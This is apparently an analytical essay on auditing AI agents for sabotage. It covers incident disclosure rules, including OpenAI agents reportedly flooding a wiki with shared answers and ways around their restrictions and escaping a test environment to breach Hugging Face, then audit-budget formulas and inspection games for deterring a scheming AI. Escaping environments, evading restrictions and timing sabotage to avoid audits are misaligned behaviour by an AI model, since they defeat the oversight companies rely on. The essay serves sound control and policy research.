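Part of the state's case is that OpenAI has not been open, and an episode from the spring gives that charge some support. On 24 May, OpenAI's agents began writing on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers later found roughly 17,000 posts there under more than 3,700 names. The agents were doing timed research tasks, and they shared answers and ways of getting around their restrictions. Some also tried to predict the next questions. This looks like another pursuit of test scores, and nobody has shown that it was sabotage.

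A moderator noticed the posts in June and began deleting them. On 21 June, someone using OpenAI's network browsed the site as a person would, and the posts stopped the next day. OpenAI said nothing publicly until 5 September, the day after the researchers published their findings. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the episode and chosen not to disclose it.

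OpenAI said it treated the posts as a research matter because they were not a security breach and resembled behaviour it had already described. That may be sincere, but it leaves out how the news could have helped others. Operators of other sites could have looked for similar posts. If OpenAI had described the wiki publicly in late June, Anthropic might also have searched its own records a month sooner, although strange posts on a forgotten website would have alarmed people less than a break-in.

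OpenAI published its promised disclosure rules on 16 September. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* also describes six cases of unexpected behaviour. Any employee can now flag a case, and safety staff decide whether to make it public. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a little more work within 12, but has set no deadline for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

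The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack would have been one of the complex cases. A suspected sabotage attempt would almost certainly be one too, since proving intent takes a long time. The rules are therefore loosest for the catches that matter most to outsiders. They are still an improvement on OpenAI's previous disclosures, which the company called "ad hoc", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Other developers have been slow too. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI all reported incidents months late, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, and the industry has no common standard.

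### When silence costs more

A company that hides a catch also risks being found out. In the invented table, publishing costs the company $25 million in legal expenses and damage to its reputation. If being exposed for hiding the catch would cost $75 million, hiding it has the lower expected cost only when the chance of exposure is below one in three.

Exposure can be expensive, as it was for Uber. In 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million of its customers and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 and kept quiet for a year. It later paid $148 million to settle with every American state, though the breach would have cost it something even without the cover-up. In 2022, a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation by concealing the breach.

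The chance of exposure depends on the kind of incident. The wiki kept a public history of its edits, so outsiders could reconstruct what the agents had done even after the moderator deleted it. When a company stops a sabotage attempt on its own computers, only its staff may know. Exposure then depends mainly on whistleblowers, which is why the attorneys general's demand that OpenAI protect them matters in practice.

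A company may also benefit from being open about an attack. Forlini reported in August that many people were praising OpenAI for its candour after two employees described the attack at a security conference. Business customers may prefer a supplier that tells them about faults, and an insurer could charge less if it could see how a company handles them. Cyber insurance policies usually require prompt notice of an incident, so a company that hides one may lose its cover. But customers and insurers can reward openness only if they can tell a careful company from a careless one, because if they only count reported incidents, the company that audits most will look the most dangerous.

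### Making companies look and report

A law can require audits whether or not they benefit the company, as Illinois's SB 315 will from 2028. But an audit in the legal sense examines a company, and need not involve reading what its AI agents did. If the auditor mainly checks whether the company followed its written procedures, the audits could catch very few sabotage attempts.

The company may also prefer a lenient auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. For some factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and spot-checked. False reports of compliance fell by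 about 80%, and the factories polluted less. A registry of AI auditors like California's could support a similar system if it helped the state assign auditors or exclude bad ones, but it would do much less if it were only a list from which companies chose freely.

Incident reporting laws can prevent a company from staying silent about a catch. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Most of these incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, but the definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls. Such deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A confirmed catch in ordinary use might well qualify, though the wiki posts probably would not.

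The duty to report an incident begins when the company discovers it, so a company that audits less has fewer incidents to report. Reporting rules therefore work better alongside compulsory audits or penalties for missing sabotage that the company should have caught.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company but don't answer to it, could help with both problems. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that on the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. If the evaluators can choose which records to read, the company is less able to avoid looking, and if they can publish without its permission, it can't keep their findings quiet. Monitoring limited to pre-release testing could still miss behaviour that appears earlier, in training, as the agents' first message board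 did.

### Protecting companies that report promptly

For half a century, aviation has used legal protection to encourage reporting. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

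The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting system in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA began collecting the reports the next year. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but not for a crime or an accident. The system has received more than two million reports.

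That protection is for individuals, but the FAA has a separate programme for airlines, which is closer to what an AI developer would need. An airline can avoid a fine if it reports an unintentional violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation at once and makes a lasting fix.

In 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed compulsory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, then kept flying them for about another week. An FAA supervisor allowed this, but the FAA later proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. An AI developer should likewise lose the protection it gets for reporting a sabotage attempt if it keeps using the model without fixing the problem.

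Other parts of the aviation model would be harder to copy. Removing names from a report does little to hide the company's identity when only a handful of companies could have built the AI model. The law would also have to separate the AI's conduct from the company's, since sabotage is deliberate by definition, even when the company's failure to prevent it was an honest mistake. A state should still be able to sue over harm to third parties using evidence from other sources, or companies could report an incident just to escape liability for it.

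Legal protection would also leave most of the gap between the company's gain and the public's. Even if it removed all $25 million of reputation and legal costs in the invented table, the company would gain only $3 million from a catch. A $2 million audit programme with a 20% chance of a catch would be worthwhile for the company only if it gained more than $10 million from a catch. Legal protection can make a company more willing to report what it finds, but in this example someone would still have to require or subsidise the audits.

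## Setting the audit budget when the response to a catch is uncertain

How many audits a company, regulator or public fund should buy depends on what people will do after a catch, which nobody knows in advance. A company could spend millions of dollars catching an AI in sabotage and then keep using it. A short calculation shows how far that possibility should reduce the audit budget.

### Finding the best number of audits

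Suppose an AI will take N actions, and auditors check n of them at random. Each check costs c. The AI has probability p of being a saboteur, and a saboteur makes k sabotage attempts. The detection rate is d.

The chance that auditors both check a particular attempt and recognise it is dn/N. They miss it with probability 1 − dn/N, and they miss all k attempts with probability (1 − dn/N)^k. So if the AI is a saboteur, the chance of at least one catch is

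P = 1 − (1 − dn/N)^k

The value of a catch, V, includes the harm it stops on the spot, h. It also includes W, the value of a proper response after subtracting what the response costs, but only if those in charge act. With a response probability of r,

V = h + rW

The audits bring an expected benefit of pVP and cost cn, so the best number of audits is the one that makes pVP − cn as large as possible. Each extra audit adds a little less than the one before, because it becomes more likely that auditors have already caught the AI. The company should keep adding audits until the next one is worth only what it costs, which happens when

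(pVkd/N) × (1 − dn/N)^(k − 1) = c

Solving this for n gives the best number of audits, n*, for an AI that makes more than one attempt:

n* = (N/d) × [1 − (cN/(pVkd))^(1/(k − 1))]

If the part in square brackets is negative, even the first audit costs more than it is worth, so the best number of audits is zero. If the formula gives more than N, the company should audit everything.

If an AI makes only one attempt, every audit adds the same amount, d/N, to the chance of a catch, so the last audit is worth as much as the first. The company should therefore audit everything if pVd is greater than cN, and nothing if pVd is smaller.

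The formula assigns no value to catches after the first. It also assumes that the AI makes the same attempts however many audits the company buys.

### An invented example

In this example with invented figures, a company's AI carries out a million actions and each audit costs $200. There is a 5% chance that the AI is a saboteur, in which case it would make 100 sabotage attempts. Auditors recognise half of the attempts they audit. A proper response to a catch would be worth $1.6 billion. The catch prevents no harm immediately, so its whole value depends on the response.

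| Response probability | Best number of audits | Cost | Chance of catching a saboteur | Expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 57,500 | $11.5 million | 95% | $56.6 million |
| 0.5 | 46,000 | $9.2 million | 90% | $26.9 million |
| 0.1 | 14,000 | $2.8 million | 50% | $1.2 million |
| 0.05 or less | 0 | $0 | 0% | $0 |

The audit budget falls to zero when the probability of a response is 0.05, because the first catch is then worth no more than it costs to find. If the AI is a saboteur, one action in 10,000 is an attempt and auditors recognise half of the attempts they see, so each audit has a one in 20,000 chance of producing a catch. At $200 per audit, a catch costs an average of $4 million. There is only a 5% chance that the AI is a saboteur, so a catch has to be worth 20 times as much, or $80 million, to justify even one audit. A catch that would be worth $1.6 billion with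 a certain response is worth $80 million when the chance of a response is 5%.

Above this threshold, the best budget grows slowly with the value of a catch. Each doubling in value justifies roughly 14,000 more audits, or $2.8 million. Raising the response probability from 0.5 to 0.9 makes a catch 80% more valuable but increases the best budget by only 25%, because the auditors already had a 90% chance of catching sabotage. A company that halves its estimate of the response probability from 0.8 to 0.4 should therefore only trim its audits, but one that halves it from 0.08 to 0.04 should cancel them because it has dropped below the threshold.

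The audit budget depends less on the response when a catch also stops immediate harm. If a catch prevented $40 million of immediate damage, the response would have to supply only the other $40 million, and the threshold would fall to 0.025. If it prevented more than $80 million of immediate damage, the company should buy some audits even if its managers would ignore every catch.

As the number of sabotage attempts falls, the best number of audits first rises and then drops to zero. At a response probability of 0.5, the best number is 9,200 for an AI that makes 1,000 attempts, and those audits have a 99% chance of catching it. For 30 attempts, the best number rises to 74,000, but the chance of a catch is only 68%. For ten attempts, the best number is zero, because random audits would cost more than the expected catches are worth. For a single attempt, a catch would have to be worth more than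 $8 billion to justify any random audits. Random audits therefore do little against an AI that rarely attempts sabotage, and a company that fears a few disastrous attempts has to rely on other protection.

### When nobody knows how managers will react

A company may have no idea whether its managers would act on a catch. If it is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average result, it can set its audit budget using only the average probability that they would. If the probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, the company should buy 46,000 audits, the same number as if it knew the probability was 0.5.

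It would do slightly better by first finding out how managers would respond to a catch. It could then buy either 57,500 audits or 14,000, depending on the answer, and its expected gain would rise from $26.9 million to $28.9 million. On these figures, a rehearsal in which managers have to decide what to do about an imaginary catch would be worth up to $2 million, if it revealed how they would really behave.

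Multiplying the average value of a response by the average chance that managers act gives too high a figure if managers are most reluctant when a response matters most. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, a response is worth $3 billion and managers have a 10% chance of acting. In the other, it is worth $200 million and they have a 90% chance. The averages are still $1.6 billion and 0.5, which multiply to $800 million, but the response adds only $240 million on average. The best number of audits falls from 46,000 to 22,000.

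### What a commitment to respond is worth

Raising the probability of a response from 0.1 to 0.5 is worth about $26 million in this example. About $16 million of that requires no extra audits, because the catches the company was already likely to make become more valuable. The rest comes from running more audits, which the higher value of a catch justifies.

Extra audits alone could not achieve this. At a response probability of 0.1, a catch is worth $160 million, and the chance that there is a saboteur to catch is 5%, so even free audits that never missed one would be worth only $8 million. A company in this position should improve its response before it hires more auditors. Raising the response probability to 0.2 would be worth $5 million.

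A plan made in advance can help by making action the default, so that anyone who wants to continue has to produce the evidence. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts makes action the default on a small scale. A similar rule for withdrawing a product would be worth far more but much harder to adopt.

A binding plan also applies when investigators wrongly confirm sabotage. Suppose that responding to an innocent AI costs $200 million and that investigators wrongly confirm sabotage by 1% of innocent AIs. Raising the response probability from 0.1 to 0.5 then adds about $0.8 million in expected costs, which barely reduces the benefit of the commitment. The commitment would stop being worthwhile only if investigators made this mistake with about a third of innocent AIs.

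If a plan commits a company to a particular response when an audit catches sabotage, managers who dread that response might audit less, just as a duty to publish findings can discourage a company from looking for them. The plan should therefore also set a minimum number of audits.

### What a clean result is worth

Most audit programmes will find no sabotage, but that result is also evidence. In the example, 46,000 audits have a 90% chance of catching a saboteur. If they find nothing, the probability that the AI is a saboteur falls from 5% to

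p(1 − P)/(1 − pP) = (0.05 × 0.098)/(1 − 0.045), or about 0.5%.

After 14,000 audits, a clean result would reduce it only to about 2.5%.

By Howard's measure, this reassurance is valuable only if it could change a decision. Suppose the company is deciding whether to give the AI access to more sensitive systems, which would gain the company $30 million if the AI is sound and lose it $1.5 billion if the AI is a saboteur. With a 5% chance of a saboteur, the company should refuse, because granting access has an expected loss of $46.5 million. A clean result from 46,000 audits would change that to an expected gain of about $22 million, enough to justify granting access. The chance of a clean result is about 95%, so auditing before deciding is worth $21 million, before subtracting the cost of the audits.

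A catch can have this part of its value even if managers keep the AI in its present job, because they might still refuse to give it a more sensitive one. If they would refuse, the company should buy about 58,000 audits even at a response probability of zero. The audits would cost $11.7 million and leave the company $13 million better off on average.

However, a clean result is weaker evidence if the detection rate is lower. If auditors recognised 5% of attempts instead of the assumed 50%, the same 46,000 clean audits would reduce the probability of a saboteur only from 5% to 4%. The company would then be giving the AI access to sensitive systems with almost no evidence that the AI is safe.

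A clean result also applies only to the kind of work that auditors sampled. OpenAI has used GPT-5.4 to monitor its internal coding agents, according to AI News. IT Brief UK reports that monitoring tens of millions of records produced about 1,000 moderate alerts and found no incidents of the highest severity. That is encouraging about coding agents, but the attack on Hugging Face came from hacking evaluations, which the monitoring did not cover at the time.

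### Where the figures could come from

Estimates of p come mostly from expert judgement. In *How will we update about scheming?*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated a roughly 25% chance that the first AIs capable of making top human experts obsolete would be scheming. That estimate, from January 2025, was for AIs more capable than any that AI companies had then, so it does not describe the agents of 2026. It also isn't quite p, because a scheming AI might wait a long time before attempting anything. The incidents of 2026 don't provide a better estimate, because investigators have not confirmed any of them as sabotage.

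Because p and V appear in the formula only as a product, the same proportional change in either has the same effect on the budget. With a response probability of 0.5, the company should buy 77,500 audits if p is 25%, less than twice as many as if p is 5%. If p is 1%, it should buy 14,000. If p is 0.1%, it should buy none, even if it is certain to respond to a catch.

The detection rate may be much lower than the 50% in the example. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that human auditors fully identified the sabotage in only 17% of cases. At that rate, the threshold for the response probability rises from 0.05 to about 0.15. If the response probability is 0.5, the company should buy 72,000 audits instead of 46,000, and it would gain about half as much from auditing. Sabotaged research is probably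 harder to recognise than a break-in, so a company needs to estimate the detection rate separately for each kind of attempt it fears.

Missing records lower the detection rate further. Fortune (2026) asked in September why OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of its agents' logs. If a tenth of the records are missing at random, a detection rate of 50% falls to 45%, and reading the remaining records more carefully cannot recover the missing ones.

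OpenAI's review of its old records gives some idea of what an audit costs. Antipov (2026) reports in *50 петабайт улик* that staff need between 45 minutes and several days for each case that software selects. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid safety researchers when it compared them with agents, 45 minutes costs about $113 and three eight-hour days cost $3,600. The $200 in the example buys 80 minutes. At $3,600 per audit, random audits would be worthwhile only if the response probability exceeded 0.9. Checking an ordinary action may well take less time than checking one that software has already found suspicious.

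Software can read records far more cheaply. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had examined more than 7 billion logs while investigating the Hugging Face attack. Dividing the estimated $4 million to $15 million of chip time by 7 billion gives about 0.06 to 0.2 cents per log. One action may produce many logs, and this price doesn't include human work, but $200 is roughly 100,000 times the higher figure.

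Constant monitoring is also expensive in total. According to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, monitoring can use about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks. OpenAI (2026) reports that by mid-August, its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computing a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000 each. If the 20% applies to that work, monitoring costs about $120 a day for the median researcher and at least $1,400 for each of the heaviest users. Irtafax is a secondary source, so the percentage is uncertain.

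People could not keep up with this work even if they did nothing else. OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's estimate that one person would need about 66 million years to read the records already in storage if they were all plain English.

But more work does not always require more audits. If the AI's actions double from one million to two million and its sabotage attempts double from 100 to 200, the best number of audits stays at about 46,000. The share of actions that are sabotage matters more than the total number of actions, much as a poll of a large country needs no more people than a poll of a small one. If the AI makes the same 100 attempts among two million actions, each attempt is harder to find, and the best number of audits rises to 64,500.

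The response probability has the least supporting evidence. OpenAI has paused training after serious incidents, but it let the June evaluation continue after an alert, and nobody has yet had to respond to confirmed sabotage.

### Choosing which actions to audit

Companies can target their audits instead of choosing what to check at random. For example, Redwood Research suggests that a company rechecking old records could look only at the most suspicious 10%.

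Suppose software ranks the million actions in the example, and the most suspicious 100,000 include 60 of the 100 attempts. Sabotage is then six times as common in that group as it is overall, so the threshold for the response probability falls from 0.05 to about 0.008. At a response probability of 0.5, the company should audit 13,400 actions from the group. These audits would cost $2.7 million and have a 98% chance of catching a saboteur, while random audits across all the work would cost $9.2 million for a 90% chance.

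This works only if the ranking is right. If the suspicious group contains only five of the 100 attempts, the same 13,400 audits have a 29% chance of success, compared with 49% if they were spread at random across all the actions. A company that trusts the ranking completely may also misread a clean result, because it has learned almost nothing about the other 900,000 actions. Companies should therefore spend part of the budget on random audits, to find attempts the software ranks as harmless and to check how often it makes that mistake.

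### The cost of false alarms

Auditors may flag an innocent action, which then has to be investigated. If they flag a share f of innocent actions and each false flag costs I to investigate, the average cost of an audit rises from c to about c + fI. With false flags on 0.1% of innocent actions and eight hours of investigation at $150 an hour, this adds only $1.20 to the $200 cost of an audit.

Less accurate auditors could change the budget considerably. If they flagged 10% of innocent actions and each false flag cost $2,000 to clear, the cost of an audit would double to $400. The threshold for the response probability would also double, to 0.1. At a response probability of 0.5, the company should buy 32,000 audits instead of 46,000, but would spend $12.9 million instead of $9.2 million.

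Large mistaken investigations can matter more than many small ones. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in computing credits. A single mistaken investigation that expensive would add about $9 to the cost of each of 46,000 audits. OpenAI's own investigation used perhaps $7 million of chip time, and a mistaken one on that scale would add about $150 per audit. Investigating in stages would avoid much of this expense.

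Real incidents that fall far short of sabotage also take up investigators' time. thezvi's *What Also Happened* relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were together examining tens of thousands of security incidents. If there were 20,000 and each took 45 minutes, reviewing them would take 15,000 hours and cost $2.25 million at $150 an hour. At three days each, the reviews would cost $72 million. Mint's *OpenAI is going month by month through rogue AI agent activity* quotes OpenAI as saying that most cases so far were of low severity, but that it had to verify each one and would need months to finish. Investigators busy with old, minor cases may be slow to reach a new, serious one.

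### Why early catches are worth more

So far, a catch on the last day has counted for as much as one on the first. In practice, an early catch usually stops more harm. It also gives the company more time to respond before it trains another model the same way.

The Hugging Face attack shows how quickly the value of a catch can fall. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed its records of the incident with its new safeguards in place. In the replay, the safeguards sent an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Staff could have prevented the breach by acting on that alert, but the same finding two days later would only have helped them limit the damage.

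Stopping the evaluation when the June alert arrived might have protected others too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also gained access to the environments of a customer of the cloud computing company Modal Labs and a user of another service.

A company can often catch an AI sooner by doing its audits earlier, without adding more. If it spreads 46,000 audits over the whole period, each sabotage attempt has a 2.3% chance of leading to a catch, and the chance of at least one catch reaches 50% after about 30 attempts. If it does all the audits on the first half of the work and the attempts come at a steady rate, that chance reaches 50% after only 15 attempts, and the overall chance of a catch stays at about 90%.

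This would fail if most attempts came later, perhaps because the AI had little chance to do serious damage until the company gave it more access. A sensible schedule therefore includes some audits throughout, with extra ones at the start and after each increase in access. Auditors also have to read their samples promptly, because a record that waits a month in a queue can no longer help stop the harm, though it may still help the company study the failure.

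### If the value of a response is mostly a guess

W is the easiest of these figures to dispute. It combines the harm a company might avoid by withdrawing an AI, the lessons for later models and the chance of a better law, and nobody can measure any of these well. A precise budget based on W may therefore look more scientific than it is.

A rough estimate of a response's value is often good enough, because the best audit budget grows slowly as that value rises. Suppose the response probability is 0.5 and the true value of a response is $1.6 billion, so the best budget buys 46,000 audits. A company that guessed half the true value would buy 32,000 audits, and one that guessed twice the true value would buy 60,000. Either mistake would reduce the company's expected gain of $26.9 million by only about $1 million.

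When the true value is well above the threshold, a large overestimate is much safer than a large underestimate. If the company guessed a tenth of the true value, it would buy no audits and lose the whole $26.9 million. If it guessed ten times the true value, it would buy 91,000 audits and lose $5.5 million.

Dividing W into parts also shows which guesses matter. Suppose stopping or retraining the AI is worth $600 million and has a 50% chance of happening, studying the failure is worth $400 million and has an 80% chance, and a political response is worth $600 million and has a 5% chance. The three add $300 million, $320 million and $30 million to the value of a catch. Leaving out the political response would reduce the best number of audits by fewer than 1,000, so this company can set its budget without settling the political question, which is the hardest of the three.

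The objection is much stronger near the threshold. At a response probability of 0.5, a response worth less than $160 million would not justify any audits, and buying 46,000 of them would lose at least $5.6 million. A company that counts only its own share of the benefit could easily value a response at less than $160 million when a public funder would not. W could even be negative if the response did harm, for example by leading to a badly designed law or handing the work to a more careless competitor.

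A company that can't tell which side of the threshold it is on can compare the two possible mistakes. If it buys 14,000 audits and the response turns out to be worth nothing, it loses $2.8 million. If it skips them and a catch would have been worth $800 million, as in the example, it misses an expected gain of $17 million after costs. The audits are worth buying as long as the company thinks there is at least a 14% chance that the higher value is right.

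## How the budget changes if the AI reacts to being audited

All these budgets assume that a saboteur makes the same number of attempts no matter how likely auditors are to catch it. An AI that knows about the audits might make fewer attempts, or none. The company would then benefit even from audits that never catch anything.

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) gave the standard economic account of deterrence. It assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. A higher chance of conviction or a harsher punishment makes the offence less attractive. For an offender who cares only about the average result, a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine deters as well as a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine. Catching people is expensive and raising a fine is not, so the cheapest policy would be to catch very few offenders and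 punish them very severely.

Becker didn't think this would always work. Offenders who like taking risks respond more to the chance of conviction than to the punishment, and early studies of seven serious crimes in the United States suggested the same. Judges and juries may also be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh. Managers could be just as reluctant to enforce a rule that withdraws a product from every customer after the AI is caught once. Such a severe penalty deters nothing if the AI expects managers to back down.

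### The inspection game

In Becker's model, only the offenders respond to what the other side does. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argued that leaving out the police's response leads to wrong conclusions. Police patrol more when drivers speed and less when they don't, so the chance of a patrol, unlike the chance of rain, depends on what drivers do. Game theorists call this kind of contest an inspection game. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace the field to arms control problems of the 1960s and describe later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring.

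In the simplest version, the AI decides whether to attempt sabotage in a given action and the company decides whether to audit it, without either knowing the other's choice. As before, an audit costs c, auditors recognise a real attempt with probability d, and a catch is worth V. The AI gains G from an undetected attempt and loses L if auditors catch it. If it behaves honestly, it gains and loses nothing.

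Suppose the AI attempts sabotage in a share q of its actions. An audit then has an expected value of qdV. The company would audit everything if this were more than c and nothing if it were less, so it is indifferent when

q = c/(dV)

If the company audits a share a of actions, the chance of catching an attempt is ad. The AI's expected gain from an attempt is (1 − ad)G − adL, which is zero when

a = G/(d(G + L))

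These two rates are the only equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its own rate. If the company audited more often, the AI would stop attempting sabotage, and the company could then save money by auditing less. If the company audited less often, the AI would attempt sabotage all the time, and the company would want to audit more.

With a detection rate d of 0.5 and G equal to 1, the company has to audit 20% of actions if L is 9 and 2% if L is 99. Nobody can measure G or L for an AI, but only the ratio between them matters. If d is below G/(G + L), the formula gives an audit rate above 100%, so even auditing every action would not deter the AI. At the 17% detection rate that Shenoy and colleagues found for sabotaged research, with G still 1, the company has to audit 59% of actions if L is 9, and no amount of auditing is enough if L is 4.

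False accusations also weaken deterrence, because the AI can be penalized even when it is honest. If auditors wrongly confirmed sabotage in 10% of the innocent actions they checked, and the AI lost as much as it would for real sabotage, the required rate at an L of 9 would rise from 20% to about 24%.

The AI's sabotage rate and the auditor's audit rate each depend on the other side's gains and losses. Tsebelis proved that a higher fine for speeding leaves the amount of speeding unchanged in equilibrium and reduces the number of patrols. He concluded that anyone who wants fewer violations should change the police's incentives.

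For a company, that means making catches more valuable or audits cheaper. In the earlier example, each audit cost $200 and there was a 5% chance that the AI was a saboteur. If a catch is worth $80 million, a saboteur at equilibrium makes 100 attempts per million actions. If a catch is worth $800 million, it makes ten. The audit rate stays the same, because the AI reduces its attempts by just enough to cancel the extra value of each catch.

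Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, compared this kind of model with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. The model predicts that inspectors will check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, and that the fines will exactly pay for the inspectors. The first prediction was roughly right, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. According to Avenhaus, one reason was that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. The formulas would fail in the same way for an AI that could tell which of its actions auditors were going to read.

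### When a firmer response means fewer audits

A higher response probability makes a catch more valuable to the company, which is a reason to buy more audits. It also increases the AI's expected loss from being caught, so fewer audits are enough to deter it. The table compares these effects for the earlier example of a million actions. It assumes that the AI would lose 99 times as much from being withdrawn as it gains from an unnoticed attempt, and would lose nothing if managers ignored the catch, so L is 99 times the response probability.

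| Response probability | Best number of audits if the AI ignores them | Audits needed to deter an AI that reacts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 57,500 | 22,200 |
| 0.5 | 46,000 | 39,600 |
| 0.1 | 14,000 | 183,500 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 336,000 |

The two numbers are equal at a response probability of about 0.45. Above that, a company that sets its budget for an AI that ignores audits will also deter one that reacts. Below it, deterrence requires more audits than the value of the expected catches can justify. At a response probability of 0.05, deterrence would cost $67 million, which is worth spending only if the attempts would do more than $67 million in damage.

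The effect on V therefore outweighs the effect on L when the AI doesn't know about the audits or doesn't care about the consequences, and in that case a firmer response justifies a larger budget. The reverse is true when the AI reacts to the audits and the company mainly wants to prevent attempts.

A company often won't know whether its AI would ignore audits or be deterred by them. Suppose the response probability is 0.9 and the 5% chance of a saboteur is split evenly between the two kinds. Catching the kind that ignores audits then justifies 43,900 audits, which is more than enough to deter the other kind. If the kind that ignores audits accounts for only a tenth of the 5%, catching it justifies 11,800 audits, and the company would need another 10,400, costing about $2.1 million, purely for deterrence.

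### Announcing the audit rate first

The equilibrium changes if the company can fix its audit rate in advance and the AI believes the company will stick to it. Avenhaus shows that an inspector who credibly announces a strategy can get the other side to obey the rules completely. With L at 99, the company would announce a rate slightly above 2%, and the AI would make no sabotage attempts. The value of a catch no longer affects the number of audits needed, so a firmer response simply makes deterrence cheaper.

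Suppose an unnoticed attempt does harm H. Without a commitment, the company is indifferent between auditing and not auditing, so it loses an average of qH per action, the same as if it never audited. With a commitment, it spends ac per action on audits and suffers no attempts. Substituting the two equilibrium rates into these expressions shows that the company loses less with the commitment when G/(G + L) is less than H/V. With L at 99, this holds whenever an unnoticed attempt does harm worth more than 1% of the value of a catch.

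Tsebelis thought his result would hold even if one side moved first, but he assumed that the police would cut their patrols once people stopped speeding. A company would be similarly tempted to cut its audits after a year in which they found nothing. If it does, and the AI notices, the audits will no longer deter sabotage. The company's commitment to keep auditing would be easier to believe if an outside body set or paid for the audits.

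A single audit rate also works badly when some actions offer the AI much more than others. Suppose 10,000 of the million actions would gain it 20 instead of 1, perhaps because they involve security software. With L at 99, the company has to audit 34% of those actions and 2% of the rest, a total of 23,200 audits costing $4.6 million. Auditing 34% of all the actions would cost $67 million. Avenhaus notes that arms control researchers also concluded that inspectors should check most often where a violation would be most profitable.

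### When audits find nothing

If audits fully deter an AI from sabotage, the company catches nothing, so it has no failure to study and no evidence to show a government, and it may still have a saboteur in its systems. A catch would be better only if the attempts missed beforehand did less damage than the catch is worth. With a response probability of 0.5 and 46,000 audits that the AI doesn't know about, a saboteur would make about 38 unnoticed attempts, on average, before auditors caught it or the work ended. Those audits would have a 90% chance of producing a catch worth $800 million, and that chance is worth about $720 million. The company would therefore gain more by catching this saboteur than by deterring it if each unnoticed attempt did less than about $19 million of damage.

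This favours unannounced audits early on, when the AI has little opportunity to do harm, and announced audits where a single successful sabotage attempt could be disastrous. If a company does both, the AI may learn about the unannounced audits from the announced ones.

A deterred AI might also wait for a better opportunity. Redwood Research points out that a scheming AI caught trying to escape would be less likely to succeed later, so much of what it risks with each attempt is its future chances. It may attempt very little at first, because a developer who discovers the problem before deployment can fix it more easily.

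Those future chances shrink if the AI expects the company to replace it soon. If L falls from 99 to 4, the audit rate needed for deterrence rises from 2% to 40%. The same can happen if the company catches the model but keeps using it. Redwood Research thinks a model that learns it has been found out might attack more often and more brazenly. A company that wants to deter an AI therefore needs to audit it more as its replacement approaches, even though a catch then leaves less time to prevent harm.

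A period without catches is also harder to interpret if the AI reacts to audits. The AI may be safe, the audits may be deterring it, or auditors may be missing its attempts. In the earlier example, 46,000 clean audits reduced the probability of a saboteur from 5% to 0.5%. If there is a 50% chance that a saboteur would respond to the audits by attempting nothing, the same clean result reduces the probability only to 2.8%. Giving the AI access to more sensitive systems would then have an expected loss of $13 million instead of an expected gain of about $22 million. More access would also increase what the AI could gain from an attempt, so an audit rate that previously deterred it might no longer be enough.

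Companies can plant known examples of sabotage among the records to estimate how often auditors miss real attempts. Telling a safe AI from a deterred one is harder. A company could announce fewer audits for some low-risk work and secretly keep checking all of it. New attempts would suggest that the audits had been deterring the AI, but a cautious saboteur might suspect a trap and still do nothing.

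### How people respond to audits

People respond to the threat of an audit, but how much depends on what the auditors can see. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011). The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and left the rest unaudited. The next year, it sent letters telling some employees that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of an audit. A third group got no letter.

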